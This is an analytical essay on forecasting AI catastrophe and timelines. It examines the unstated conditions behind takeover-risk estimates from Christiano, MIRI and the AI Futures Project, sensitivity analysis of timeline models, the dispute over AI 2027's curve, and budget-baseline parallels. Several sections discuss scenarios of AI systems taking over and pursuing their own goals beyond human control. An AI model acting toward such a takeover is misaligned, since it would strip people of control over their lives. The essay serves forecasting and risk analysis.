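Many people who publicly state a probability of catastrophe don't say what response they assume. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. One is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, which Hinton called a reasonable number to give governments. The other, from April 2024, puts the "existential threat" at more than 50%. Neither quotation mentions regulation or safety work, and the second gives no time frame. Hinton may have had different periods, events or human responses in mind, but the quotations alone don't show whether he did.

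Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, state the condition on their forecast. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, a condition that holds safety knowledge at roughly its current level. They also believe that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept all their claims and still put the overall risk at 20%, if they were confident that governments would act.

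### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that neither an ordinary person nor the American president could stop them.

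The opening sentence has no condition, but Christiano soon supplied one. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hopes governments will slow development sharply, making the true figure lower. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as adding that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. Christiano also gave one-year figures, some of them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

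| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| AI takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high" |
| AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that cause much delay | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About one in three |
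| Normal life ends because of misaligned AI | 1 year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |

The 20% and the 10% refer to different events, so they need not conflict. The 20% includes people whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage, as well as those AI kills or enslaves.

If only a superintelligence could take over, the one-year risk of a takeover at full speed can't be higher than the one in three chance that superintelligence exists, so "significantly more than 10%" means somewhere between 10% and 33%. For the overall figure to be near 10%, Christiano must give a fair amount of weight to developers slowing down or taking precautions. For example, if the chance of full speed is one in three, a 20% risk at full speed and a 5% risk otherwise average to 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks developers probably won't slow down significantly.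 Someone who agrees with him but accepts the rest of Christiano's reasoning should put the overall risk close to the full-speed risk.

A decision to slow down might also fail. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is so weak that an adversary could steal a dangerous system one of them had held back, and race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix this, which would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. The benefit he hopes for from a slowdown therefore depends on better security as well as political will.

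The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) that in September he had said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without stronger alignment. That condition holds safety methods fixed and leaves the date open, so the forecast can't be compared directly with the coin flip.

Coverage dropped some of these conditions within days. In an early Newsweek report, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) writes that AI may try to take over in the next three years but doesn't mention the speed of development. Wilkins's article for Futurism begins by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so, whereas Christiano had given those odds over three years, for the fastest and most dangerous course. Wilkins quotes that condition two paragraphs later. Mowshowitz's summary keeps the condition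 but omits the three-year period.

### The 75% and 40% example

The AI Futures Project gives the risk both at full speed and with a response, but only for a hypothetical case. Its post on pacing American AI companies discusses a rule that would cap the risk each company may run. In the post's example, outside assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to take 1.5 years from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They think this takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that the rule could reduce the chance to around 40% with the United States still ahead of China.

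The group assumes both percentages "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. The 35-point difference between them is therefore not a finding about what regulation can achieve. It also does not isolate the effect of speed, because the rule would give companies reason to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving and to use safer but more expensive designs.

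The next step in the example also holds the length of takeoff fixed. The group assumes three leading companies and translates the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each. At that rate, if the companies' risks are independent, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months, which is close to the length of a full-speed takeoff. But the group also expects a limit on monthly risk to give people much more time. If takeoff lasted three years, a limit of 1% a month per company would allow a total risk of 66%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.5%. To cap the total risk, a regulator therefore has to decide the number of months as well as the monthly limit.

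### How speed and safety effort interact

Carlsmith writes that, "other things equal", faster progress gives the world less time to learn from failures and correct them. Other things probably won't be equal, because people who see AI advancing quickly may work harder on safety. A formula helps to separate these effects:

P(*C*) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *r*(*t*).

*C* is a catastrophe, *T* is the year in which dangerous AI arrives, and *r*(*t*) is the risk if it arrives in year *t*. The sum runs over all possible arrival years. New evidence about timelines changes the first factor, P(*T* = *t*). The second factor, *r*(*t*), depends on how much safety work people have done by year *t*, and therefore on both the date and the yearly effort.

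For an invented example, suppose that

*r* = 60% × 2^(−*W*/8),

where *W* is the amount of safety work done after 2026, measured in years of work at the 2026 pace. With no further work the risk is 60%, and every eight years of work halves it. Dangerous AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2030, a 50% chance of arriving in 2034 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2042. New evidence then halves all the waiting times, so the dates become 2028, 2030 and 2034. The middle columns show the risk for each arrival date.

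| Timeline and yearly safety effort | Earliest date (25%) | Middle date (50%) | Latest date (25%) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates, 2026 effort | 42% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Earlier dates, 2026 effort | 50% | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Earlier dates, effort doubles | 42% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Earlier dates, effort triples | 36% | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Earlier dates, effort halves | 55% | 50% | 42% | 50% |

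A forecaster who holds yearly effort fixed raises their risk estimate from 29% to 41%. If effort triples, the risk falls to 21%, lower than before the alarming news. If effort doubles, the risk stays at 29%, because twice the effort for half the time produces the same amount of work. A third forecaster might change the dates but hold the risk given AI constant. That also gives 29%, which is right if effort doubles, although the forecaster never considered effort.

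If we count only catastrophes from AI that arrives by 2035, the original risk is 26%, because the 2042 arrivals are excluded. With earlier dates and doubled effort, it rises to 29%. The eventual risk is the same in both cases, but more of it comes from AI that arrives by 2035.

The row with halved effort covers the possibility that alarm could also make things worse. If each company thinks its rivals are close to superintelligence, it may move researchers and chips from safety to capabilities. Carlsmith makes the related point that, without strong coordination, safety methods that cost money or reduce what a system can do put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

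Extra effort probably can't make up for lost time as easily as the formula allows, because some research has to happen in sequence and much of the most useful work may need AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If that is right, *r* is above 50% for 2027 however much companies spend on safety. Assuming a lot of extra effort instead of none would then barely change the estimate for 2027, though it could greatly change estimates for the 2030s.

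### Which way hidden conditions push

Sceptics sometimes dismiss risk estimates as too high because the forecasters ignored how society would react. People who are more worried can reply that the older estimates are too low because they used timelines that were far too long. Both complaints are fair to some estimates, and other factors push in each direction.

| What the forecaster holds fixed or leaves out | Likely error in the risk estimate |
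|---|---|
| Laws, recalls and bans after early accidents | Too high |
| More safety work as dangerous AI comes closer | Too high |
| A collapse in investment before the deadline | Too high |
| Algorithms improving faster than assumed | Too low |
| AI speeding up AI research | Too low |
| Rivals stealing models during a slowdown | Too low |
| Competition drawing effort away from safety | Too low |
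| Other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse | Too low |

A published warning can itself cause some of the reactions in the first two rows.

The direction of the error differs between estimates. Carlsmith's original 5% already accounts for a response, so its old timeline is the larger problem, and the figure looks too low by Carlsmith's own method. It also covers only AI that seeks power, not people who use AI to seize power for themselves. Christiano's 50/50 estimate is too high when quoted without its condition, because his overall estimate is lower. A shorter timeline would raise Ord's figure, which already allows for society's response. Adjusting every risk estimate down, or every one up, would correct some of these and make others worse.

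Estimates may also be too high because of who makes them. Carlsmith noted that the friends and colleagues who discuss AI risk most are heavily selected for worrying about it, and tried to allow for this. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises may instead make an estimate too low, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged of their own ten-step estimate.

Superforecasters and experts disagree about how much AI will change the world, and part of that disagreement may concern society's response. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of economic growth above 15% by 2100, while the median expert on existential risk gave 19%. Growth that fast would be a strong sign of transformative AI. If both groups thought such AI equally dangerous once it existed, the experts' risk estimate would be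 about seven times the superforecasters', even if the groups agreed about laws and safety work.

A superforecaster who expects governments to restrain AI would also give a low probability to explosive growth, so the superforecasters' 2.75% may already assume a government response. With their figures, Cotra's model gives a 60% chance of having enough computation for transformative AI by 2100. Enough computation doesn't guarantee explosive growth, but the gap is so large that most superforecasters must have expected something outside the model to get in the way, or doubted the model's basic method. Expecting technical failure, slow adoption or strict regulation would produce the same low number, but these imply very different things about how dangerous AI would be if governments did nothing.

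## Measuring how much a conclusion depends on what is held fixed

The most direct way to test how much a forecast depends on a factor that is held fixed is to change that factor and rerun the model. In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst sets every input to a central value, moves one input to a low and a high value, records how the result changes, and resets that input before moving the next. This method takes few model runs and is easy to explain, and anyone can try it on a model whose website has sliders.

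These tests are flawed because they also assume "all else equal." Each measures the effect of changing one input while no other input responds, which is often unrealistic in AI forecasting.

### When inputs move together

Take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute, with training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold. Those rates are 0.556 and 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, so

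*T* = 12 / (0.556 + 0.477) = 11.6 years.

Now suppose that growth in compute falls by half, to 0.278 orders of magnitude (about 1.9-fold) a year. A one-at-a-time test leaves the algorithms alone:

*T* = 12 / (0.278 + 0.477) = 15.9 years.

But algorithmic progress partly depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments and some savings grow with scale. If algorithmic progress also falls by half, then

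*T* = 12 / (0.278 + 0.239) = 23.2 years.

The slowdown in compute therefore causes a delay of 11.6 years instead of 4.3. The actual delay may be between the two figures or below both, since a shortage of chips could lead developers to look harder for algorithms that save compute.

| What algorithmic progress does when compute growth halves | Algorithms, gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
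| Speeds up by a quarter | 3.9× | 13.7 |
| Stays the same | 3.0× | 15.9 |
| Slows by a quarter | 2.3× | 18.9 |
| Slows by half | 1.7× | 23.2 |

Write *c* for the growth rate of compute and *a* for that of algorithms. The full effect of a small change in *c* is

d*T*/d*c* = ∂*T*/∂*c* + (∂*T*/∂*a*) × (d*a*/d*c*).

A one-at-a-time test measures only the first term, the effect of compute alone, and omits the second, the effect that comes through algorithms. If the two rates rise and fall in proportion, the second term is 86% as large as the first, so the test misses nearly half the effect of even a small slowdown.

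One-at-a-time analysis also leaves most combinations untried. A model with ten inputs, each with a low and a high value, has 1,024 combinations of extremes. The analyst runs 20 cases plus the central one, and none of them has more than one input at an extreme. If a very early date requires three inputs to be favourable at once, the analysis will never produce it.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from every distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then estimates how much of the spread in the results comes from each input, usually with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

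Let *Y* be the model's output, such as the number of months until a milestone, and *X*ᵢ one of its inputs. The first-order index is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*).

E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average output when *X*ᵢ has a particular value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance in *Y* the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of *X*ᵢ.

The total index is

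*S*ₜᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*),

where *X*₋ᵢ means every input except *X*ᵢ. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned everything except *X*ᵢ.

Suppose, for example, that the time horizon has to double either 4 or 12 more times before AI can automate coding, that each doubling takes either 3 or 9 months, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The gap between 4 and 12 doublings is smaller than the uncertainty Kokotajlo described in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post about its model. He was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or AI would need a horizon of 100 years, and those are ten doublings apart.

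| Months until the milestone | 3 months per doubling | 9 months per doubling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings needed | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 12 doublings needed | 36 | 108 | 72 |
| Average | 24 | 72 | 48 |

The four results have a variance of 1,296. The two row averages, 24 and 72, have a variance of 576, so the first-order index for the number of doublings is 576 / 1,296, or 0.44. The column averages are also 24 and 72, so the index for the doubling time is also 0.44. Together the two indices add up to 0.89. The remaining 0.11 is an interaction, because the longer doubling time adds 24 months if 4 doublings remain but 72 months if 12 remain. Each input's total index includes this interaction, so it is 0.56.

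The gap between an input's total and first-order indices measures how much of its influence depends on the values of other inputs. An input with a first-order index near zero can still matter a great deal. In takeoff models, the gap is probably large for σ, which sets how far research labour can replace compute, because σ hardly matters until labour has grown substantially.

A standard procedure for estimating both indices takes (*k* + 2) × *N* runs, where *k* is the number of inputs and *N* the number of random draws. With ten inputs and 1,000 draws, that is 12,000 runs, which takes little compute for most AI forecasting models.

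In some runs of a timeline model, the milestone never arrives, so the waiting time is infinite and its variance is undefined. The analyst can avoid this by choosing a different output, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2030. A harder problem is that the standard indices assume independent inputs. If compute and algorithmic progress are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the output's variance between them. The analyst can make the dependence explicit by modeling algorithmic growth as a function of compute and treating the strength of the link as an uncertain input.

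The AI Futures Project's December model includes some dependence of this kind, since it assumes that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. In 17% of all runs, and 35% of those that reach Superhuman Coder in 2027, improvements in research taste alone would make capabilities accelerate at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Short timelines and fast takeoffs therefore go together in the model, partly because of this assumption. Kokotajlo was not sure they should, because companies will have accumulated far more chips if AI takes longer to arrive, which could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

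### Errors the indices cannot detect

An input that the analyst fixes at one value has a Sobol index of exactly zero, however important it is. An input with too narrow a range gets an index that is too low. In Bio Anchors, for example, Cotra's assumed rates of algorithmic progress ranged from about 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year. With compute growing at the assumed 2.8-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22.8 years at the lower rate and 20.2 at the higher. A sensitivity analysis over this range would therefore have put the effect of algorithms at less than three years. At the true rate of about threefold a year, closing the gap takes 13.0 years.

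A factor that the model leaves out, such as diminishing returns in the AI 2027 timelines model, has no sensitivity index. Varying the inputs also doesn't show whether an equation is wrong, for example whether a relationship modeled as a straight line should be a curve.

Analysts can partly account for uncertainty about a model's structure by making the structure an input. They write two or more versions of an equation, give each a probability, and sample from them in the simulation. This only covers the versions somebody has thought of, but the results are often more informative than further work on the parameters. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

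Running a model backwards is another useful check. If the equations hold for the future, they should also give sensible values for the years before the forecast began. The check needs no new data, and it revealed an error in the AI 2027 timelines model that changing the inputs had not.

### What published models show

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has the most extensive public results. Epoch AI ran simulations that drew all the uncertain inputs from Davidson's distributions.

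| Output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of full economic automation | 2029 | 2043 | After 2100 |
| Years from 20% to 100% automation of the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100% automation of research and development | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Years from 5% to 20% growth in world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

In Davidson's model, setting every input to his best guess gives full automation in 2040 after a takeoff of about five years. Varying the inputs together gives a median date of 2043 and a median takeoff of about three years, even though his beliefs about the inputs are the same in both cases. A single run with best-guess inputs is therefore a poor estimate of the median result.

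Subtracting one published median date from another is also misleading. The median dates for 20% and 100% automation are 2038 and 2043, five years apart, but the median time between the two milestones is 2.9 years. These figures differ because the run with the median date for one milestone is usually not the run with the median date for the other.

The outputs also differ in what they leave out. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact, and warns that the impact figures don't account for possible delays, such as regulations that keep AI out of use. A shortage of physical capital can also hold back economic growth even when AI's cognitive abilities are already enormous. Finding that a factor barely affects the growth of AI capabilities therefore doesn't show that it barely affects the economy.

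Crox later re-ran the model, changing first the growth rates and then the training requirement, and this moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. How much of the shift each change explains depends partly on the order in which they were made.

GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, reaches AGI in 2034 with its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project. Users can change inputs such as the returns to research, the limits on hardware efficiency and the compute needed for full automation. They can also change some of the model's structure. In the basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight makes every investment decision. One optional module makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. Another makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits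 go to other people, which leads to too little investment. A third option sets whether workers whose jobs AI takes over all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force permanently.

These switches are a good way to test a model's structure, but they cover only two extremes for displaced workers. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI and has no switch to add it. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use the same brain-based method to set the training requirement, so similar dates from the two would be weak evidence that the requirement is right.

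The clearest published test of a model's structure is Kokotajlo's, from December 2025. The AI Futures Model normally assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Kokotajlo instead assumed a plain exponential trend, in which every doubling takes the same amount, and left the other inputs unchanged. This delayed the forecast arrival of Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When Kokotajlo also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the forecast moved to 2030.

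Kokotajlo gave no date for the accelerating curve with the four-month doubling time, so these runs don't show whether the curve's shape matters less when doublings are faster. The result depends on whose settings the test starts from. A reader who made the same change on the model's website, where Lifland's settings were the default, got 2042, more than a decade after Lifland's published median.

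Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in this test, especially the horizon required for Automated Coder. On the natural reading, a horizon of one month means that a company is better off using the AI for tasks much shorter than a month and hiring a human for much longer ones. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Anyone who prefers an exponential trend therefore needs a different definition of the horizon, and probably a different requirement. At four months per doubling, raising the requirement from one month to 100 years adds about 3.4 years. The five-year result is a fair measure of how the equation behaves, but it may not match the forecast of anyone who believed in an exponential trend.

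### titotal's criticism of AI 2027

The dispute over the curve's shape began in June 2025, when *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, focused on the simpler of the forecast's two methods, which started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the level of a Superhuman Coder. The forecasters put about 45% of the weight on an accelerating curve, in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

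The time needed for *n* doublings on this curve is

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*),

where *T*₀ is the length of the first doubling and *d* is 0.9. As *n* grows, *d*ⁿ shrinks to nothing and *T* approaches *T*₀ / (1 − *d*), or 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon required for a Superhuman Coder appears in the limit, so today's capability makes surprisingly little difference to the date. titotal noted that AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and still pass any threshold before the end of 2029.

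The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a working month (167 hours), leaving out any help from automated research. The last column uses the method the forecasters later recommended, which the reply below explains.

| Starting horizon | Exponential, 4.5 months per doubling | Accelerating, first doubling takes 4.5 months | Accelerating, whole curve shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months | 28 months |
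| 7.5 minutes | 47 months | 30 months | 33 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17 years | 45 months | 162 years |

A reader ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, because more than half the weight was on other curves, but the most likely date was still 2026. Lifland at first replied that a median of 2035 was very different from one of 2027, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

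The forecasters had also fixed the 15-minute start and the 10% reduction across all runs. A variance-based analysis of the original simulation would therefore have given the 10% reduction an index of zero, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

titotal's broader objection was that the data could not choose between curves. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal concluded that people should look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer an alternative forecast.

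titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3–30%. In the second method, which the forecasters preferred, titotal found that a curve fitted to a benchmark of AI research tasks did not feed into the simulation. The forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would reach the top of that benchmark, using the curve only as a guide.

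### The reply and what changed

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted that the backward run had exposed a bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research. Fixing it moved the median for Superhuman Coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

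They didn't accept that the model was bad. They argued that such revisions are normal in a young field and that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition. They have a point about intuition, but the corrections nearly doubled the predicted wait, measured from the model's publication in April 2025.

The forecasters later thought they should have given acceleration more than 45%, for two reasons. An AI that outperforms humans at every task length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. They also argued that very long tasks mostly depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Because 1,000-year and 2,000-year tasks require the same skills, moving from one to the other should be easier than moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

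They answered the point about nanoseconds by changing what the test holds fixed. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should also face much slower doublings. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling too, which shifts the whole curve to the right. The last column of the table does this, and starting at 15 nanoseconds now causes a delay of about 160 years instead of 16 months. For a realistic error, such as a true horizon of 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the delay is five months, up from less than two.

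This is a good answer to the extreme case, but it doesn't remove the dependence on *d*. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 1 / (1 − *d*) times the length of the first doubling. That is 10 times when *d* is 0.9, 12.5 times at the newer median of 0.92 and 3.3 times at 0.7. Lifland estimated *d* by judging how hard it would be to extend the horizon at different lengths, without first checking what the answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. Lifland didn't consider this strong evidence, but thought it was substantial compared with the little other evidence available.

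titotal was right that the choice of curve largely determined the early dates, and the forecasters were right that 11 data points couldn't settle the choice without some argument about what a horizon means. A reader of the headline date needed to know both things. The forecasters made the 10% reduction an uncertain input in a mid-2025 update, then replaced the whole model in December. The new model kept the same type of curve.

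### Three methods that agreed

By August 2026 the group wanted methods that depended less on the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two: extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI developer. Together with the time horizon, these gave three "anchors" for Automated Coder, which produced similar dates. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

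The speed-up method has a simple version with three inputs. Let *U* be today's speed-up, *U*\* the speed-up at Automated Coder and *D* the time in which the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles. Then

*T* = *D* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's August estimates, given earlier (*U* = 2, *D* = 5 months and *U*\* = 20), imply a date of May 2028 for Automated Coder. The table replaces these estimates one at a time with other figures the group discussed, then changes two together.

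| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Today's speed-up is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Today's speed-up is 4 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder requires a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |
| Today's speed-up is 4 and the gain doubles every 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The last row matters because the two inputs come partly from the same source. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 after a correction for an unusually strong model. If employees exaggerated only in the later survey and the true figure was 2, the uncorrected doubling time would be 3.5 months instead of two. Today's speed-up would then be lower and its growth slower, and both changes would move the date in the same direction. Kokotajlo argues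 in defence that employees' bias affects the growth rate only if the bias has changed over time.

It is unclear how independent the three anchors are. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters before calculating any dates, and was struck that the anchors "gave basically the same answer, independently". But the group acknowledged that it might still have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before choosing the inputs for the speed-up method.

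The methods also share most of the model. In the full version, each anchor helps to set the effective compute that Automated Coder requires, and one simulation then calculates when a company will have that much. In the notation of the opening section, the group has three estimates of the requirement *R* but only one path for the growth rate *g*. All three dates use the same projections of compute and human labour and the same returns to research. AI Futures Project member Brendan Halstead pointed out that nobody had updated those projections since December, and expected more spending on AI than they assumed. Updating them would move all three dates together.

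The two methods also use overlapping data. The revenue method links revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the correction to the speed-up survey uses Anthropic's trend on its own version of that index. Anthropic is prominent in both the survey results and the revenue trend. If its models improved unusually fast for a temporary reason, both methods would give dates that are too early. Revenue and speed-ups would be connected even without shared data, because companies pay for coding tools that make their engineers faster.

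Shared errors make agreement between methods less informative. Suppose three methods each estimate a date with a standard error of two years. If their errors are independent, the average has an error of 1.2 years and two methods typically differ by 2.8 years, so close agreement would be surprising and reassuring. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 1.9 years and two methods typically differ by only 1.3 years. The three methods then give about as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and they would usually agree even when they were all wrong.

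The time-horizon method depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and the speed-up method depends on it much less. If the two methods give similar dates, a mistake about the curve is less likely to be distorting the forecast. But their agreement is very little evidence about the growth path that both methods assume.

The differences between forecasters support this reading. Their final medians for Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, and their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. The medians differed by up to 26 months, partly because Lifland and Halstead added time for problems the model might have missed, whereas changing the method barely moved Kokotajlo's date. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged as the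 dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

Kokotajlo mentioned a fourth method, comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This method doesn't use the simulation, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario and chose which measures to track. One of those measures was AI's effect on the speed of research.

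In August, the agreement among the three methods made Lifland and colleagues somewhat more confident, and Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they moved their forecast for Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, to 2027. The new evidence concerned the pace of AI research. All three methods had taken that pace from the same simulation, so comparing their results could not have revealed a problem with it.

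## How a forecast can state its conditions and be tested

For decades, forecasters in other fields have published figures that assume something stays fixed. Some have worked out how to label these figures and check them afterwards, and AI forecasters could copy much of this. They should expect some confusion, though, because readers in those fields still mistake conditional figures for predictions.

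### Budgets under current law

The closest parallel is the budget baseline that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares for the US Congress. By law, it estimates what taxes, spending and deficits would be if current laws generally stayed the same. The February 2026 baseline (CBO, 2026) includes laws in place on 14 January 2026, and the economic forecast behind it uses trade policy as of 20 November 2025. Anyone can therefore check whether a new law or tariff falls before or after the relevant cut-off.

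Under those conditions, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% by 2036. One condition failed the same month, when the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's tariffs. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expected the ruling to add $2 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2036. CBO later raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, attributes the increase mainly to lost tariff revenue.

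Alternative scenarios show how much such conditions matter. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB, 2026) calculated that debt would reach 131% of GDP if the court struck down the tariffs and Congress also extended some temporary tax and health provisions. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* varies the economy instead of the law. Each of its four scenarios adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion. The tariff ruling had more than five times the effect of the largest scenario, so a reader who saw only those four might wrongly think the baseline was accurate to within 2%. AI forecasters who vary the doubling time but not the politics risk understating their uncertainty in the same way.

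CBO also scores its own projections, and before comparing one with the outcome, it adds the estimated effects of any laws passed since. By long-standing convention, it doesn't adjust for tariffs that a president imposes, so their effects count as errors. For 2025, however, CBO (2026) published the results with and without an adjustment for those tariffs.

| Projection of the 2025 deficit | Actual deficit, with customs duties included | Actual deficit, with customs duties excluded |
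|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $214 billion smaller than projected | $95 billion smaller |
| January 2025 | $101 billion smaller than projected | $13 billion larger |

The January projection looks too pessimistic with the duties included and slightly too optimistic without them. The new tariffs therefore explain the whole error, and they also hid a small one in the other direction. CBO calls this a simplified test because tariffs affect other taxes as well. The line between laws and presidential decisions is a little arbitrary, but CBO drew it before it knew the results, so it can't move the line to make its forecast look more accurate.

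Readers still mistake conditional baselines for forecasts. In January 2001, CBO's baseline, which assumed that laws would not change, showed surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the following decade. The government instead ran deficits totaling $6.2 trillion, and TaxProf Blog published the headline "CBO: Our 2001 Ten-Year Budget Projection Was Off by $11.8 Trillion". But CBO (2011) attributed $8.5 trillion of the swing to new laws and only $3.3 trillion to the economy and technical errors, and wrote that baselines are "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes". An error of $3.3 trillion is still large, and the split is rough because CBO used its original estimate of each law's cost. For example, it counted the 2008 bank rescue as $189 billion of legislation, although its later estimate was $19 billion, and classified the difference as technical.

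### Central banks, climate scenarios and audits

The Bank of England's main inflation forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, even if the Bank does not intend to follow it. The Bank publishes that path, along with its assumptions about energy prices and government spending, and adds a second forecast in which rates stay where they are.

In November 2022, markets expected UK interest rates to peak at about 5.25%. Assuming that path, the Bank of England forecast a long recession and inflation of about zero in three years, far below its 2% target. The governor, Andrew Bailey, explained that rates would probably have to rise by less than markets thought. Many headlines reported the long recession without mentioning the assumed rate path. Rates reached 5.25%, but the recession was short and shallow, and inflation was above 3% in late 2025. Because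 rates roughly followed the assumed path, they don't explain the forecast's errors. People outside the Bank can tell this only because it published the path.

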